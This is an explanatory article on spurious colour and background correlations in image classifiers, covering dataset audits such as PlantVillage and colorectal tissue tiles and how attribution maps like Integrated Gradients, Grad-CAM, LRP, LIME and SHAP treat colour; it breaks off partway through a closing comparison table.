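# Spurious colour correlations in image classifiers and what attribution maps reveal about them

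## What a colour shortcut is and why test accuracy hides it

Julia Winkler of the University of Heidelberg and colleagues tested how violet surgical ink on the skin affects a melanoma classifier, a program that scores close-up photographs of moles for skin cancer (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019). The classifier was approved as a medical device in Europe. The ink raised its melanoma scores, so it labelled more harmless moles as cancer.

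Doctors probably marked the moles they found suspicious, so surgical ink and melanoma often appeared together in the classifier's training photographs, even though ink is not a symptom. This is a spurious colour correlation, in which a colour goes with the label for a reason unrelated to the task and the classifier comes to depend on it. Auditors usually look for this dependence with attribution maps, which mark the pixels that influenced a prediction.

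### How a classifier learns from coloured pixels

Training starts with images that each have a label, such as "melanoma" or "harmless". A neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, turns each image into a score for every label. The training program compares the scores with the correct labels, computes a penalty for the errors, and adjusts the values to reduce the penalty, repeating this many times. The procedure doesn't specify which properties of the image the network should use.

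Developers normally shuffle the collection, then hold back part of it as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. In diagnosis, sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the classifier catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) matter more. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, an app flagged five of the six melanomas that tissue examination had confirmed, a sensitivity of 83%, though on very few cases. Measured against the combined judgement of dermatologists and two other AI devices, the same app had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 83%. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), Winkler's team concluded that the surgical ink markings increased the false-positive rate, which means they lowered specificity.

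A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel: the amounts of red, green and blue. A leaf photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is therefore a list of 196,608 numbers. The format is awkward for anyone who wants to study colour, because dimming the light changes all three numbers at once. Hue, saturation and lightness re-express the same information as the position on the colour wheel, the strength of the colour, and how light or dark it is. W3C's *CSS Color Module Level 4* (2022), a standard for web pages, sets out the conversion. Scale red, green and blue (R, G, B) to run from 0 to 1, and let M be the largest of the three and m the smallest. Then:

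- Lightness: L = (M + m) / 2
- Saturation: S = (M − L) / min(L, 1 − L)
- Hue, if red is largest: 60° × (G − B) / (M − m), plus 360° if the result is negative
- Hue, if green is largest: 60° × (2 + (B − R) / (M − m))
- Hue, if blue is largest: 60° × (4 + (R − G) / (M − m))

A healthy green leaf with RGB values (0.3, 0.6, 0.2) has a hue of 105°, a saturation of 50% and a lightness of 40%. A yellowing leaf at (0.8, 0.7, 0.2) has a hue of 50°, close to pure yellow at 60°. If a cloud halves the light on the yellowing leaf, all three RGB values halve, but hue and saturation stay the same and only lightness drops, from 50% to 25%.

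The conversion has two weaknesses that matter in an audit. First, a pure grey has no hue, and for a near-grey, such as a slate table, a tiny change in the stored values can move the hue to the opposite side of the colour wheel. Second, its lightness values don't match the lightness people see. W3C notes that pure blue and pure yellow both have a lightness of 50%, although blue looks much darker. In CIE Lab, a colour space derived from experiments on human vision, their lightness is about 30% and 98%.

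### Shortcuts and the four kinds of colour cue

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the available data because of a correlation that is not part of the task and may not hold when the model is used. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) largely popularised the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Their examples include a network that recognises cows on grass but fails when the cow is on a beach.

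*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines the terms more formally. A correlation between a feature and the label is spurious, however strong it is, if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Because the spurious correlation is in the data and the shortcut is in the model, an auditor has to establish each separately. For example, after finding that most of the diseased leaves were photographed on brown tables, the auditor still has to show that the classifier uses the tables.

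The same survey traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, because waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from how the images were collected, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Better sampling can remove the signature problem, but a representative sample of the world would still show waterbirds on water. Using a larger dataset doesn't help much by itself either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

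A colour cue is any colour property of an image that correlates with the label, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Sorting colour cues by where the colour appears in the image is useful because different tests expose cues in different places.

The colour may belong to an object beside the subject, such as surgical ink or the coloured patches that appear next to harmless moles in some skin-image collections. Such an object has edges and a location, so an auditor can point to it and cover it up.

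A colour shortcut may rely on the colour of the background, such as the grass behind a cow or the table under a leaf. In skin images, the background is the healthy skin around the lesion. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairness in skin diagnosis, explains that this skin carries no diagnostic information, but if one diagnosis appears more often on lighter skin, a model can treat the surrounding tone as evidence for that diagnosis.

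An overall tint is a colour or brightness shift across the whole image, caused by lighting, camera, scanner or stain. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) discusses it as part of capture bias, which also includes photographers' habits. The leaves in PlantVillage, a popular public dataset, were photographed outdoors against grey or black backgrounds, on sunny or cloudy days. If most leaves with one disease happened to be photographed on cloudy days, a classifier could predict the disease from the light. Removing the background would not remove this cue, because the same light fell on the leaf. A person may also fail to notice the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the make of an MRI scanner among the shortcuts found in medical models, and warns that some such signals are invisible to humans.

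Finally, the colour may belong to the subject itself, which makes it hard to call the cue spurious. One of PlantVillage's 38 classes is tomato yellow leaf curl virus, which has yellowing as a symptom, and dermatologists look for dark pigment in moles. Colour is not spurious in itself, because a classifier that ignored these colours would be less accurate.

Some spurious cues can be identified by where they are in the image. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) applied this approach to a large collection of everyday photographs. Crowd workers judged whether each visual feature that a network used was part of the main object, part of a separate object, or background, and the last two counted as spurious. By this criterion, 160 of 1,160 features were spurious. The method works for wires, water and flowers, but not for a leaf's colour, which is on the main object whether it comes from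 a virus or from the evening sun. Warm light that raises red by a fifth and lowers blue by a fifth moves the healthy leaf above from a hue of 105° to about 93°, more than a fifth of the way to the yellowing leaf's hue.

A classifier can misuse a colour even when that colour is a real symptom. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that call a cat an elephant when the cat has an elephant's skin texture. Elephants do have that texture, but the networks treat it as enough to identify one. A classifier that equates yellow with virus would make the same mistake on a leaf that is yellow from age or lack of nitrogen. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. A tool could reasonably rely on yellow if it only has to pick out unhealthy-looking plants, but not if it has to name the disease. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*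 (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) concludes that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. For colour, this means a plant pathologist or a dermatologist has to decide, because no calculation on the pixels can settle the question.

### Why a test set from the same source rewards the shortcut

Suppose a team photographs 500 diseased and 500 healthy leaves for a test set, the same way it photographed its training images. In both sets, most diseased leaves lie on a brown table and most healthy ones on a grey table. The team then tries the classifier on a new farm, where table colour is unrelated to disease. The counts below are invented.

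| | Same source, brown table | Same source, grey table | New farm, brown table | New farm, grey table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased leaf | 450 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| Healthy leaf | 50 | 450 | 250 | 250 |

The rule "brown table means diseased" is right 900 times out of 1,000 on the same-source test set, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. It therefore scores higher on that test set than a rule that depends only on the leaf and is right 85% of the time on either table. On the new farm, the leaf rule still scores 85%, but the table rule scores 50%, no better than chance. On a farm where every table is brown, the table rule would call every leaf diseased, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

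In this example, a classifier that can use both kinds of evidence gets the most answers right by following the table rule every time. If the errors of the two rules are unrelated, they disagree on about 220 of the 1,000 same-source images, and the table rule is right on 135 of those. Real networks weigh graded evidence and usually rely on both to some degree, but training still pushes them towards the table. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives further reasons why training tends to produce shortcuts: they are often easier to learn than the relevant features, and they are often less noisy. A very large network can also memorise the few training images that break the pattern (here, the diseased leaves on grey) instead of learning what disease looks like.

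Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured the effect using overall brightness as the cue. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, darkened half of the animal images and lightened half of the vehicle images, and trained networks to tell the two classes apart. They also trained what amounts to a control model in the same way, but on data where brightness carried no information about the label, because they had darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random pair of images, one from each class, in the right order, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

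| Training data | Test: brightness goes with the label | Test: brightness unrelated to the label | Test: no brightness change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness goes with the label | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Brightness unrelated to the label (control) | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |

A developer who saw only the first column of results would choose the worse model. On images with ordinary brightness (last column), the shortcut model did nearly as well as the control. It had therefore learned a good deal about animals and vehicles, but misleading brightness was enough to override that knowledge.

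More test images from the same source would not have revealed any of this, because they would repeat the correlation. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of separating stars from moons. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels or position can all pass a same-source test, and distinguishing them requires images in which those properties are no longer correlated.

### How attribution maps became the usual detector

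Two cases did much to persuade researchers that explaining a classifier's predictions could expose a shortcut more quickly than collecting such images. The earlier case comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around that image. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible basis for its predictions. After seeing the LIME explanations, three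 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

The result is real, but it is modest because the team built the flaw in on purpose and nearly half the students had suspected the background before they saw any explanation. Retellings have exaggerated the case. Adebayo and colleagues cite it as evidence about Inception-V3, a large image network, but the classifier was a simple statistical model that took its inputs from an early layer of an Inception network.

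The horse classifier was a more convincing case because nobody had planted the shortcut. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs. One was a neural network and the other was an older type of model built on Fisher vectors, which summarise local image patterns. Their test scores on horses were almost the same, at 81.6 and 80.5. The team applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output score among the pixels. The maps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the older model they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a photographer's watermark. The older model no longer recognised the horse when the team removed the watermark,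 and it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse when they pasted the watermark onto it.

Cutting and pasting the watermark proved that the model relied on it. The map was used only to choose where to cut, and even that use is now in dispute, since Clark and colleagues found that maps highlight watermarks that carry no information about the label. The watermark was also not a colour cue, because the older model worked on greyscale versions of the photographs.

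A less famous finding from the same study is closer to colour. The neural network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the strips that software had added at the image borders to make the pictures square. In aeroplane photographs, those strips were mostly plain blue. The team missed this when they looked through the maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only when they grouped the maps by computer. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. A map that marks the border does not show whether the network responded to the blue, the smoothness, or both.

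## Checking whether the images contain a colour or background cue

A classifier can only learn a colour shortcut if colour correlates with the label in its training images, so an auditor can look for the correlation before examining the model. The auditor first agrees with a domain expert on what colour should mean, then compares colours between classes and between image sources. Next, the auditor trains a classifier too weak to do the real task and compares its score with the score from guessing.

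### What colour should mean for the task

The expert's list comes first because the later tests pick up every colour difference between classes, including those a good classifier should use. For leaf diseases, a plant pathologist might write that brown spots are evidence, that general yellowing is weak evidence, and that the table, the weather and the camera's colour balance are not evidence. Writing the list before the tests also makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

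The answer is less obvious for stained tissue. Pathologists commonly dye slides with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. The shade depends on the tissue, the laboratory's chemicals and the scanner, so many developers apply stain normalisation, which shifts all images towards a common palette. *FLEX-LBP* (2026), a paper on texture classification, argues against normalising one colorectal cancer benchmark because all its images come from a single centre, where stain colour is constant and informative, and normalising would discard that information. One older method in the paper's comparison was 3.3 percentage points more accurate on colour images than on grey ones.

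That reasoning holds for a score on that benchmark but not for a classifier that a second hospital will use with its own stains, so the list should also record where the classifier will be used.

### Comparing colours by class and by source

The auditor next makes a table with one row per image, giving its label, camera, site and date. An object mask, which outlines the subject, lets the auditor measure the colours of the subject and background separately. Plotting these measurements by class shows whether colour correlates with the label, and plotting them by camera, site and date often shows why. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, found very strong colour casts in some batches of PlantVillage images. If one batch holds most of the examples of a disease, its colour cast becomes a cue for that disease.

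Hue is awkward to average because it is an angle on the colour wheel. The ordinary mean of 350° and 10°, both red, is 180°, which is cyan. Sorting images into hue ranges is simpler, with a separate group for backgrounds too grey to have a reliable hue.

Suppose an auditor has 200 leaf photographs, 100 from each of two farms, and sorts them by typical background hue.

| Background | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
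|---|---|---|---|
| Brown (hue 15° to 45°) | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Green (hue 75° to 150°) | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Grey (saturation below 10%) | 33 | 57 | 90 |
| All | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If background had nothing to do with disease, each row would be 60% diseased, like the whole set. The brown row would then hold 54 diseased and 36 healthy leaves. The chi-squared statistic adds up the gaps between the observed counts (O) and these expected counts (E), and Cramér's V rescales the result to run from 0 (no association) to 1:

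- χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 8.2 + 12.3 + 0 + 0 + 8.2 + 12.3 = 40.8, allowing for rounding
- V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1))) = √(40.8 / 200) = 0.45, where n is the number of images and k is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns, here 2

With 200 images and no real association, V would exceed 0.17 only about one time in twenty. Always answering "diseased" is right for 60% of the photographs, while answering "diseased" on brown or green and "healthy" on grey is right for 72% (144 of 200).

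The auditor then splits the table by farm. At the first farm, 80 photographs have brown backgrounds, 10 green and 10 grey, and 90% of the leaves are diseased on every background. At the second, 10 have brown backgrounds, 10 green and 80 grey, and 30% of the leaves are diseased on every background. V is zero within each farm, so the association arises because the farm with more disease also has more brown backgrounds. A classifier could still use the background colour, but the auditor now has reason to suspect other differences between the farms too, such as the camera or the light.

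### Classifiers that see only colour

A table like this tests one colour property at a time. To test several together, the auditor can reduce each image to a few numbers that exclude the features the task is meant to depend on, and train a simple model on them. Average red, green and blue values are a good start because they discard all shape and texture.

In *NCT-CRC-HE*, Ignatov and Malivenko (2024) tested whether colour alone could predict the class of tiles in a popular colorectal tissue dataset. Its 100,000 training tiles, small squares cut from slide scans, fall into nine classes such as fat, mucus and tumour. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, correctly classified 53.8% of the test tiles from their average red, green and blue values alone, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. With a colour histogram, which counts how many pixels fall in each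 range of intensity, it reached 82.2%. The 7,180 test tiles came from 50 other patients, so the forest could not have succeeded by recognising slides from its training set.

Some of these differences are biological. A lymphocyte is mostly nucleus, so a tile full of lymphocytes looks blue-purple in any laboratory. Others are not features a pathologist would use to identify tissue. Many of the fat and background tiles had been heavily JPEG-compressed, while tiles of debris and normal mucosa had lost much less detail. Almost half of the debris tiles in the test set had an oversaturated blue tint. Ignatov and Malivenko suspect that stain normalisation, which is meant to remove colour cues, caused the tint by pushing blue past the highest value the file could store.

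A small neural network reached 97.7% on the dataset's own test tiles. *STARC-9* (2025), which introduced a rival dataset, found that models trained on the original dataset scored below 90% on independent images from Stanford. A shortcut could explain the gap, but so could ordinary differences in slide preparation.

Before calling any such score high, the auditor has to know what guessing would achieve. Picking among K classes at random is right 1/K of the time. Always answering with the largest class can do far better. If 90% of moles in a test set are harmless, for example, always answering "harmless" scores 90%. A weak classifier has to beat both figures. *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset* (Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) lists 14,317 tumour tiles, the largest class, among the 100,000 in the colorectal data, so always answering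 "tumour" would be right about 14% of the time. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of guessing the largest class. It averages the share of correct answers within each class, so any program that always gives the same answer scores exactly 1/K. The classifier using the three colour averages scored 50.5% on the colorectal data.

### Eight background pixels in PlantVillage

In the best-known test of this kind on crops, Noyan used even less of the image, taking only eight pixels from each PlantVillage photograph, four at the corners and four at the midpoints of the sides. The leaf is normally in the middle, so these pixels record the backdrop and the light, and Noyan regards them as pure noise with respect to disease. They make up less than 0.1% of the background. A random forest with default settings, trained on a random 80% of the images, assigned 49.0% of the remaining images to the correct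 class out of 38.

Random guessing would score 2.6%. Always guessing PlantVillage's largest class would score roughly 10%, and the result exceeds that too. As a control, Noyan ran the same procedure on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits centred on a uniform background. The forest scored 11.7% there, against a chance level of 10%, so the procedure does not produce high scores by itself.

Noyan concluded that the dataset has a large capture bias and that models trained on it will do worse even on new images taken in similar conditions. Noyan also thought 49% was an underestimate, because the forest used so little of each background and had not been tuned.

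PlantVillage often has several photographs of the same leaf, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The random forest could then match a test photograph to the backdrop of the same leaf from the training set. Mohanty and colleagues kept all photographs of a leaf on one side of the split where they had the records to do so, which covered 41,112 of 54,306 images. An auditor should do the same, and should group by patient or by day of photography where those apply. It is also worth checking that no leaf reaches the edge of the frame.

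One remedy is to cut out the leaf and remove the background. Mohanty and colleagues had already tried this because they worried that their networks might be learning the lighting and the apparatus. They trained separate networks on the colour photographs, greyscale copies and leaf-only copies. The table gives the accuracy of their best and worst set-ups.

| Version of the images | Best: pretrained GoogLeNet, 80% of images for training | Worst: AlexNet from scratch, 20% of images for training |
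|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99.35% | 91.30% |
| Greyscale | 97.98% | 85.53% |
| Leaf only | 99.24% | 89.69% |

Removing the background lowered the best network's score by about a tenth of a point, and removing colour lowered it by 1.4 points. Each network was trained separately on one version of the images, so the table shows how much information remains once a cue is removed. A network trained in colour could still have relied on colour, even though the greyscale network did well without it. Greyscale copies also keep brightness, so a photograph taken on a cloudy day still looks darker. The leaf-only network scored 31.4% on 121 photographs from the web, so training on leaves alone did not produce a classifier that worked well on images from other sources.

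Noyan tried to show directly that cut-out leaves keep the bias by training a random forest on a single measure of how blurred each image was. It scored 11.7% on whole images, 10.0% on leaves alone and 10.8% on backgrounds alone. Noyan compared these scores with the 2.6% expected from random guessing, but they are weak evidence because always naming the largest class would also score about 10%. The stronger reason to expect bias in a cut-out leaf is that it still shows the lighting it was photographed under.

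Mohanty and colleagues expected that a larger and more varied set of photographs would be enough to raise accuracy substantially. Noyan disagreed, and pointed to an extended dataset with 58 classes in which 28 classes had only laboratory photographs and 18 had only field photographs. A network trained on it can rule out many classes based only on whether a photograph was taken in the laboratory or in the field. Noyan advises listing the nuisance factors before taking any photographs, then holding them constant or randomising them across classes. For a dataset that already exists, the most important step is to test the network on a separate set of images that matches the intended use.

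### Patches from the corners of the image

Lior Shamir's research group has run a broader version of the background test, using 20-by-20-pixel patches from the four corners and the centre of each image. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four common networks on whole images from eight plant datasets, then enlarged the patches to full size and tested the same networks on them. The accuracies below are averaged over the networks, and the patch accuracies are also averaged over the five positions.

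| Dataset | Random guessing | Whole images | Patches | Patches, with equal numbers per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% | Above chance for two of four networks |
| DeepWeeds | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | Close to chance |
| OpenSprayer | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% | Above chance for all four networks |
| Cassava | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% | Above chance for some networks |
| Sugarcane | 9.1% | 77.5% | 16.9% | Not tested |
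| PlantVillage (15 classes) | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% | Not tested |
| Oxford 102 Flower | 1.0% | 86.2% | 1.7% | Not tested |
| PlantDoc | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% | Not tested |

The team counted six of the eight datasets as ones where the networks classified patches better than random guessing. The last column shows how much of that comes from unequal class sizes. For DeepWeeds, the networks were right on about half of the patches, but their average sensitivity across the nine weed classes was about 11%, the chance level. This happens when one class makes up half of the images and the networks give nearly every patch the same answer. When the team tested on equal numbers from each class, the networks no longer beat chance on DeepWeeds. All four networks still beat chance in the balanced tests only for OpenSprayer, a set of images for deciding where to spray weeds. The modest margins for Sugarcane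 and PlantVillage could also come from class sizes, since the team did not balance those sets. Each balanced test used a single random draw of images, so small differences in its results mean little.

In the group's pathology study, *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) trained new networks on the patches themselves for thirteen cancer datasets. They reported up to 93% accuracy from regions they describe as having no clinically relevant content. That figure comes from DermaMNIST, a collection of mole photographs, where all four networks scored 93.42% on each of the four corners, just below the 94% to 95% they reached on whole images. The sixteen identical scores most likely mean that every network predicted the same class for every patch.

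The team repeated some tests with equal class sizes and report that accuracy on DermaMNIST patches often stayed above 90%. If the test images were also balanced, always guessing one class cannot explain that result. The published numbers for ISIC-2018, another skin collection, do not fit a balanced test set, because one network's scores on whole images are possible only if about 38% of the test images were cancers. Always answering "no cancer" would then be right 62% of the time. Accuracy on the patches was between 61% and 64%, with fewer than 9% of the cancers detected. On ISIC-2019, accuracy on the balanced patches was close to chance.

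The slide datasets need a different caution. With equal numbers of cancerous and harmless images, patches from images of breast tissue magnified 40 times gave 70% to 80% accuracy for most networks. But the corner of a tissue image usually contains stained tissue, and even a patch too small for a pathologist to make a diagnosis may have a colour or texture that is a real sign of disease. Corner patches from the skin and plant images are cleaner tests, as long as the mole or leaf does not fill the frame.

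Neither study establishes whether the networks were responding to colour. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) followed up in November by examining individual hidden neurons, the intermediate units of a network, in the plant networks. They compared the patches that activated each neuron strongly with those that activated it weakly. A search program then looked for a measurable image property that separated the two groups, and the team checked each match on held-out patches. Of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a type of property, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. Measures of edges passed most often (64.5%), followed by two measures of texture (60.9% and 48.5%).

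The study never tested colour, so its results can't show that texture matters and colour doesn't. The team asked a language model which properties to test at each depth of the network. It assigned colour histograms and overall intensity only to early layers, and the study began at the middle ones. The matches are also correlations, and the team says they do not establish what influences a network's decisions. A simpler way to isolate colour is to replace each patch with its average colour and run the patch test again. If the score stays about the same, colour alone is enough to produce it.

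### An available cue and a used cue

All these tests can show that the images contain a colour or background difference from which a model could predict the label, but not that a particular classifier uses it. In the studies by Noyan, by Ignatov and Malivenko, and by Okonoda and colleagues, the model that used the cue was a new one trained only on that cue. A network given the whole leaf has better evidence available.

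The test by Dalal and colleagues comes closer to showing whether a network uses the background, because their networks had trained on whole images. A network that classifies bare soil correctly must have learned something about soil, but its answer for a whole photograph may still depend mostly on the plant. A low score doesn't show that the network ignores the background either. An enlarged patch looks like nothing in its training set, so it may fail to recognise a colour that it does use in normal photographs. On PlantVillage, a random forest trained on just eight pixels reached 49% accuracy, while networks trained on whole leaves reached 12.9% on patches, even with fewer classes to choose from. The 49% measures what the backgrounds contain, whereas the 12.9% reflects both what the networks learned and how poorly they handle unfamiliar input.

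Rodrigues and colleagues found a similar gap in the colorectal tiles. They measured how well logistic regression could tell the tissue classes apart from colour intensity alone, before and after several kinds of stain normalisation. Normalising made the classes harder to separate by colour, though no method removed the differences completely. Neural networks trained on each version were about equally accurate, so the colour differences that normalisation removed were not necessary for that accuracy. The network trained on the original tiles may still have used them, because a network can rely on a cue even when it could be as accurate without it.

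If a weak classifier scores no better than guessing, that is evidence only against cues its input captures. A classifier given only eight pixels at the edge of a photograph would miss a coloured sticker near the centre, and one given only the average colour would hardly detect a sticker covering 1% of the image. For each cue found, the auditor should record where it is in the image and which classes it favours, since both determine what to look for in an attribution map and what to change in an intervention test.

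## Computing an attribution map and what happens to colour in it

After an auditor finds a colour cue in the images, attribution maps can suggest whether the classifier responds to it. Each map scores the pixels or regions of a photograph by their influence on one output of the network. That output is normally a logit, the score for one class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. A leaf classifier with 38 classes therefore has 38 possible maps for each photograph.

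"Influenced" has no single definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method builds in assumptions that users rarely see, such as which baseline image to compare the photograph with. For colour, the choices that matter most are the baseline and how to combine the red, green and blue scores. Either choice can remove a colour cue from the map.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

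The simplest method measures how fast the score f changes when x_i, the value of one colour channel at one pixel, changes slightly. This rate is the gradient, ∂f/∂x_i. If the gradient is 0.25, raising x_i by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.0025. One backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every channel of every pixel in the photograph.

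A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the input, so it can miss a colour that the network relies on heavily. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though f would fall to 0 if x were 0. A leaf classifier would behave the same way if its virus score stopped rising once a leaf was clearly yellow.

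Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids the problem by averaging the gradients on a straight path from a baseline image x′ to the photograph x. In practice the software takes m evenly spaced steps:

- IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f/∂x_i, where the k-th gradient is the one at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in f.

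With enough steps, the scores for all pixels and channels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If the sum is far from this difference, the auditor needs to use more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article on the method, used 500. Completeness holds for any baseline, so this check can't show whether the baseline was a good choice.

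### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of on the pixels. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a stack of feature maps, small grids in which each number records how strongly a learned pattern is present at that place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each feature map A^k a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the Z cells of that map. They then add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero:

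- Weight of feature map k: a_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂f/∂A^k_ij, summed over all cells (i, j)
- Map: L_ij = max(0, Σ a_k × A^k_ij), summed over all feature maps k

In VGG, a widely used image network, the last convolutional layer gives a 14 by 14 map. Software stretches this map to the size of the photograph, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a 16-pixel square. A smooth glow around a leaf edge may therefore come from the stretching. The auditor can use an earlier layer with a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that such maps were much worse at separating classes.

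Setting negative totals to zero also removes evidence against the class. If a grey table lowers the score for "diseased", the Grad-CAM map for "diseased" is blank over the table. The auditor also has to compute the map for "healthy" to have a chance of seeing the table's effect.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse classifier, starts from the class score and divides it up backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron j passes its share of the score, its relevance R_j, to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The contribution of input i is z_ij = x_i × w_ij, its value times its weight, and z_j is the neuron's total. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) gives the most common version, the ε rule:

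- R_i = Σ R_j × z_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j)), summed over the neurons j that input i feeds

The small constant ε prevents division by a number close to zero when contributions cancel. Another version, the αβ rule, distributes α times the relevance among the positive contributions and β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α + β = 1.

These settings matter for colour because a neuron that detects a hue typically subtracts one channel from another. For example, a neuron that computes red minus green for a pixel with RGB values (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) receives contributions of 0.6 and −0.4, which total 0.2. If the neuron's relevance is also 0.2, the rules divide it between the two channels as follows.

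| LRP setting | Red | Green | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.001 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.13 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

All four settings are in use. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) used the first and third, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used the second, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used the fourth for a neural network. With α = 1 and β = 0, the green channel drops out, and the neuron appears to respond to red alone. With ε = 0.1, a third of the relevance disappears. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says the main problem with these variants is that such settings must be adjusted to each dataset.

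### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

The remaining methods alter the photograph and record how the classifier's score changes. They don't need the network's gradients, so they are the only ones that work on a commercial app that returns just a score.

Occlusion covers one patch at a time with a plain colour. The patch's importance is f(x) minus the score for the covered image. The fill colour works like a baseline image, so covering a brown table with a brown patch changes very little.

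LIME, the method from the wolf and husky experiment, first divides the photograph into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies with a random selection of segments hidden, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model to the results. If z_s is 1 when segment s is visible and 0 when it is hidden, LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

- Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w_0 + Σ w_s × z_s)]², summed over the copies z

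where π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weight w_s is the importance of segment s. If the software fills a hidden segment with that segment's own average colour, it removes the texture but leaves the colour in place, and a classifier that uses only the colour will hardly react.

SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings fairly among its players. The players here are n image features, such as segments, and v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present. The importance of feature i is the average change from adding it, over every order in which the features could arrive:

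- φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i

The auditor has to choose how the software represents absent features. It can replace them with fixed or randomly drawn values, or estimate their probable values from the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that these methods give the same results only when the features are independent. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, and neither are the red, green and blue values of one pixel.

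An exact calculation needs 2^n scores, so software samples a limited number of orders. Even one order takes n runs of the network, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels to add. SHAP on photographs therefore usually uses segments or gradient-based approximations.

| Method | What it measures | Resolution | Main settings | Cost per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
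| Plain gradient | Effect of a tiny change | Each channel of each pixel | How to combine channels | One forward and one backward pass |
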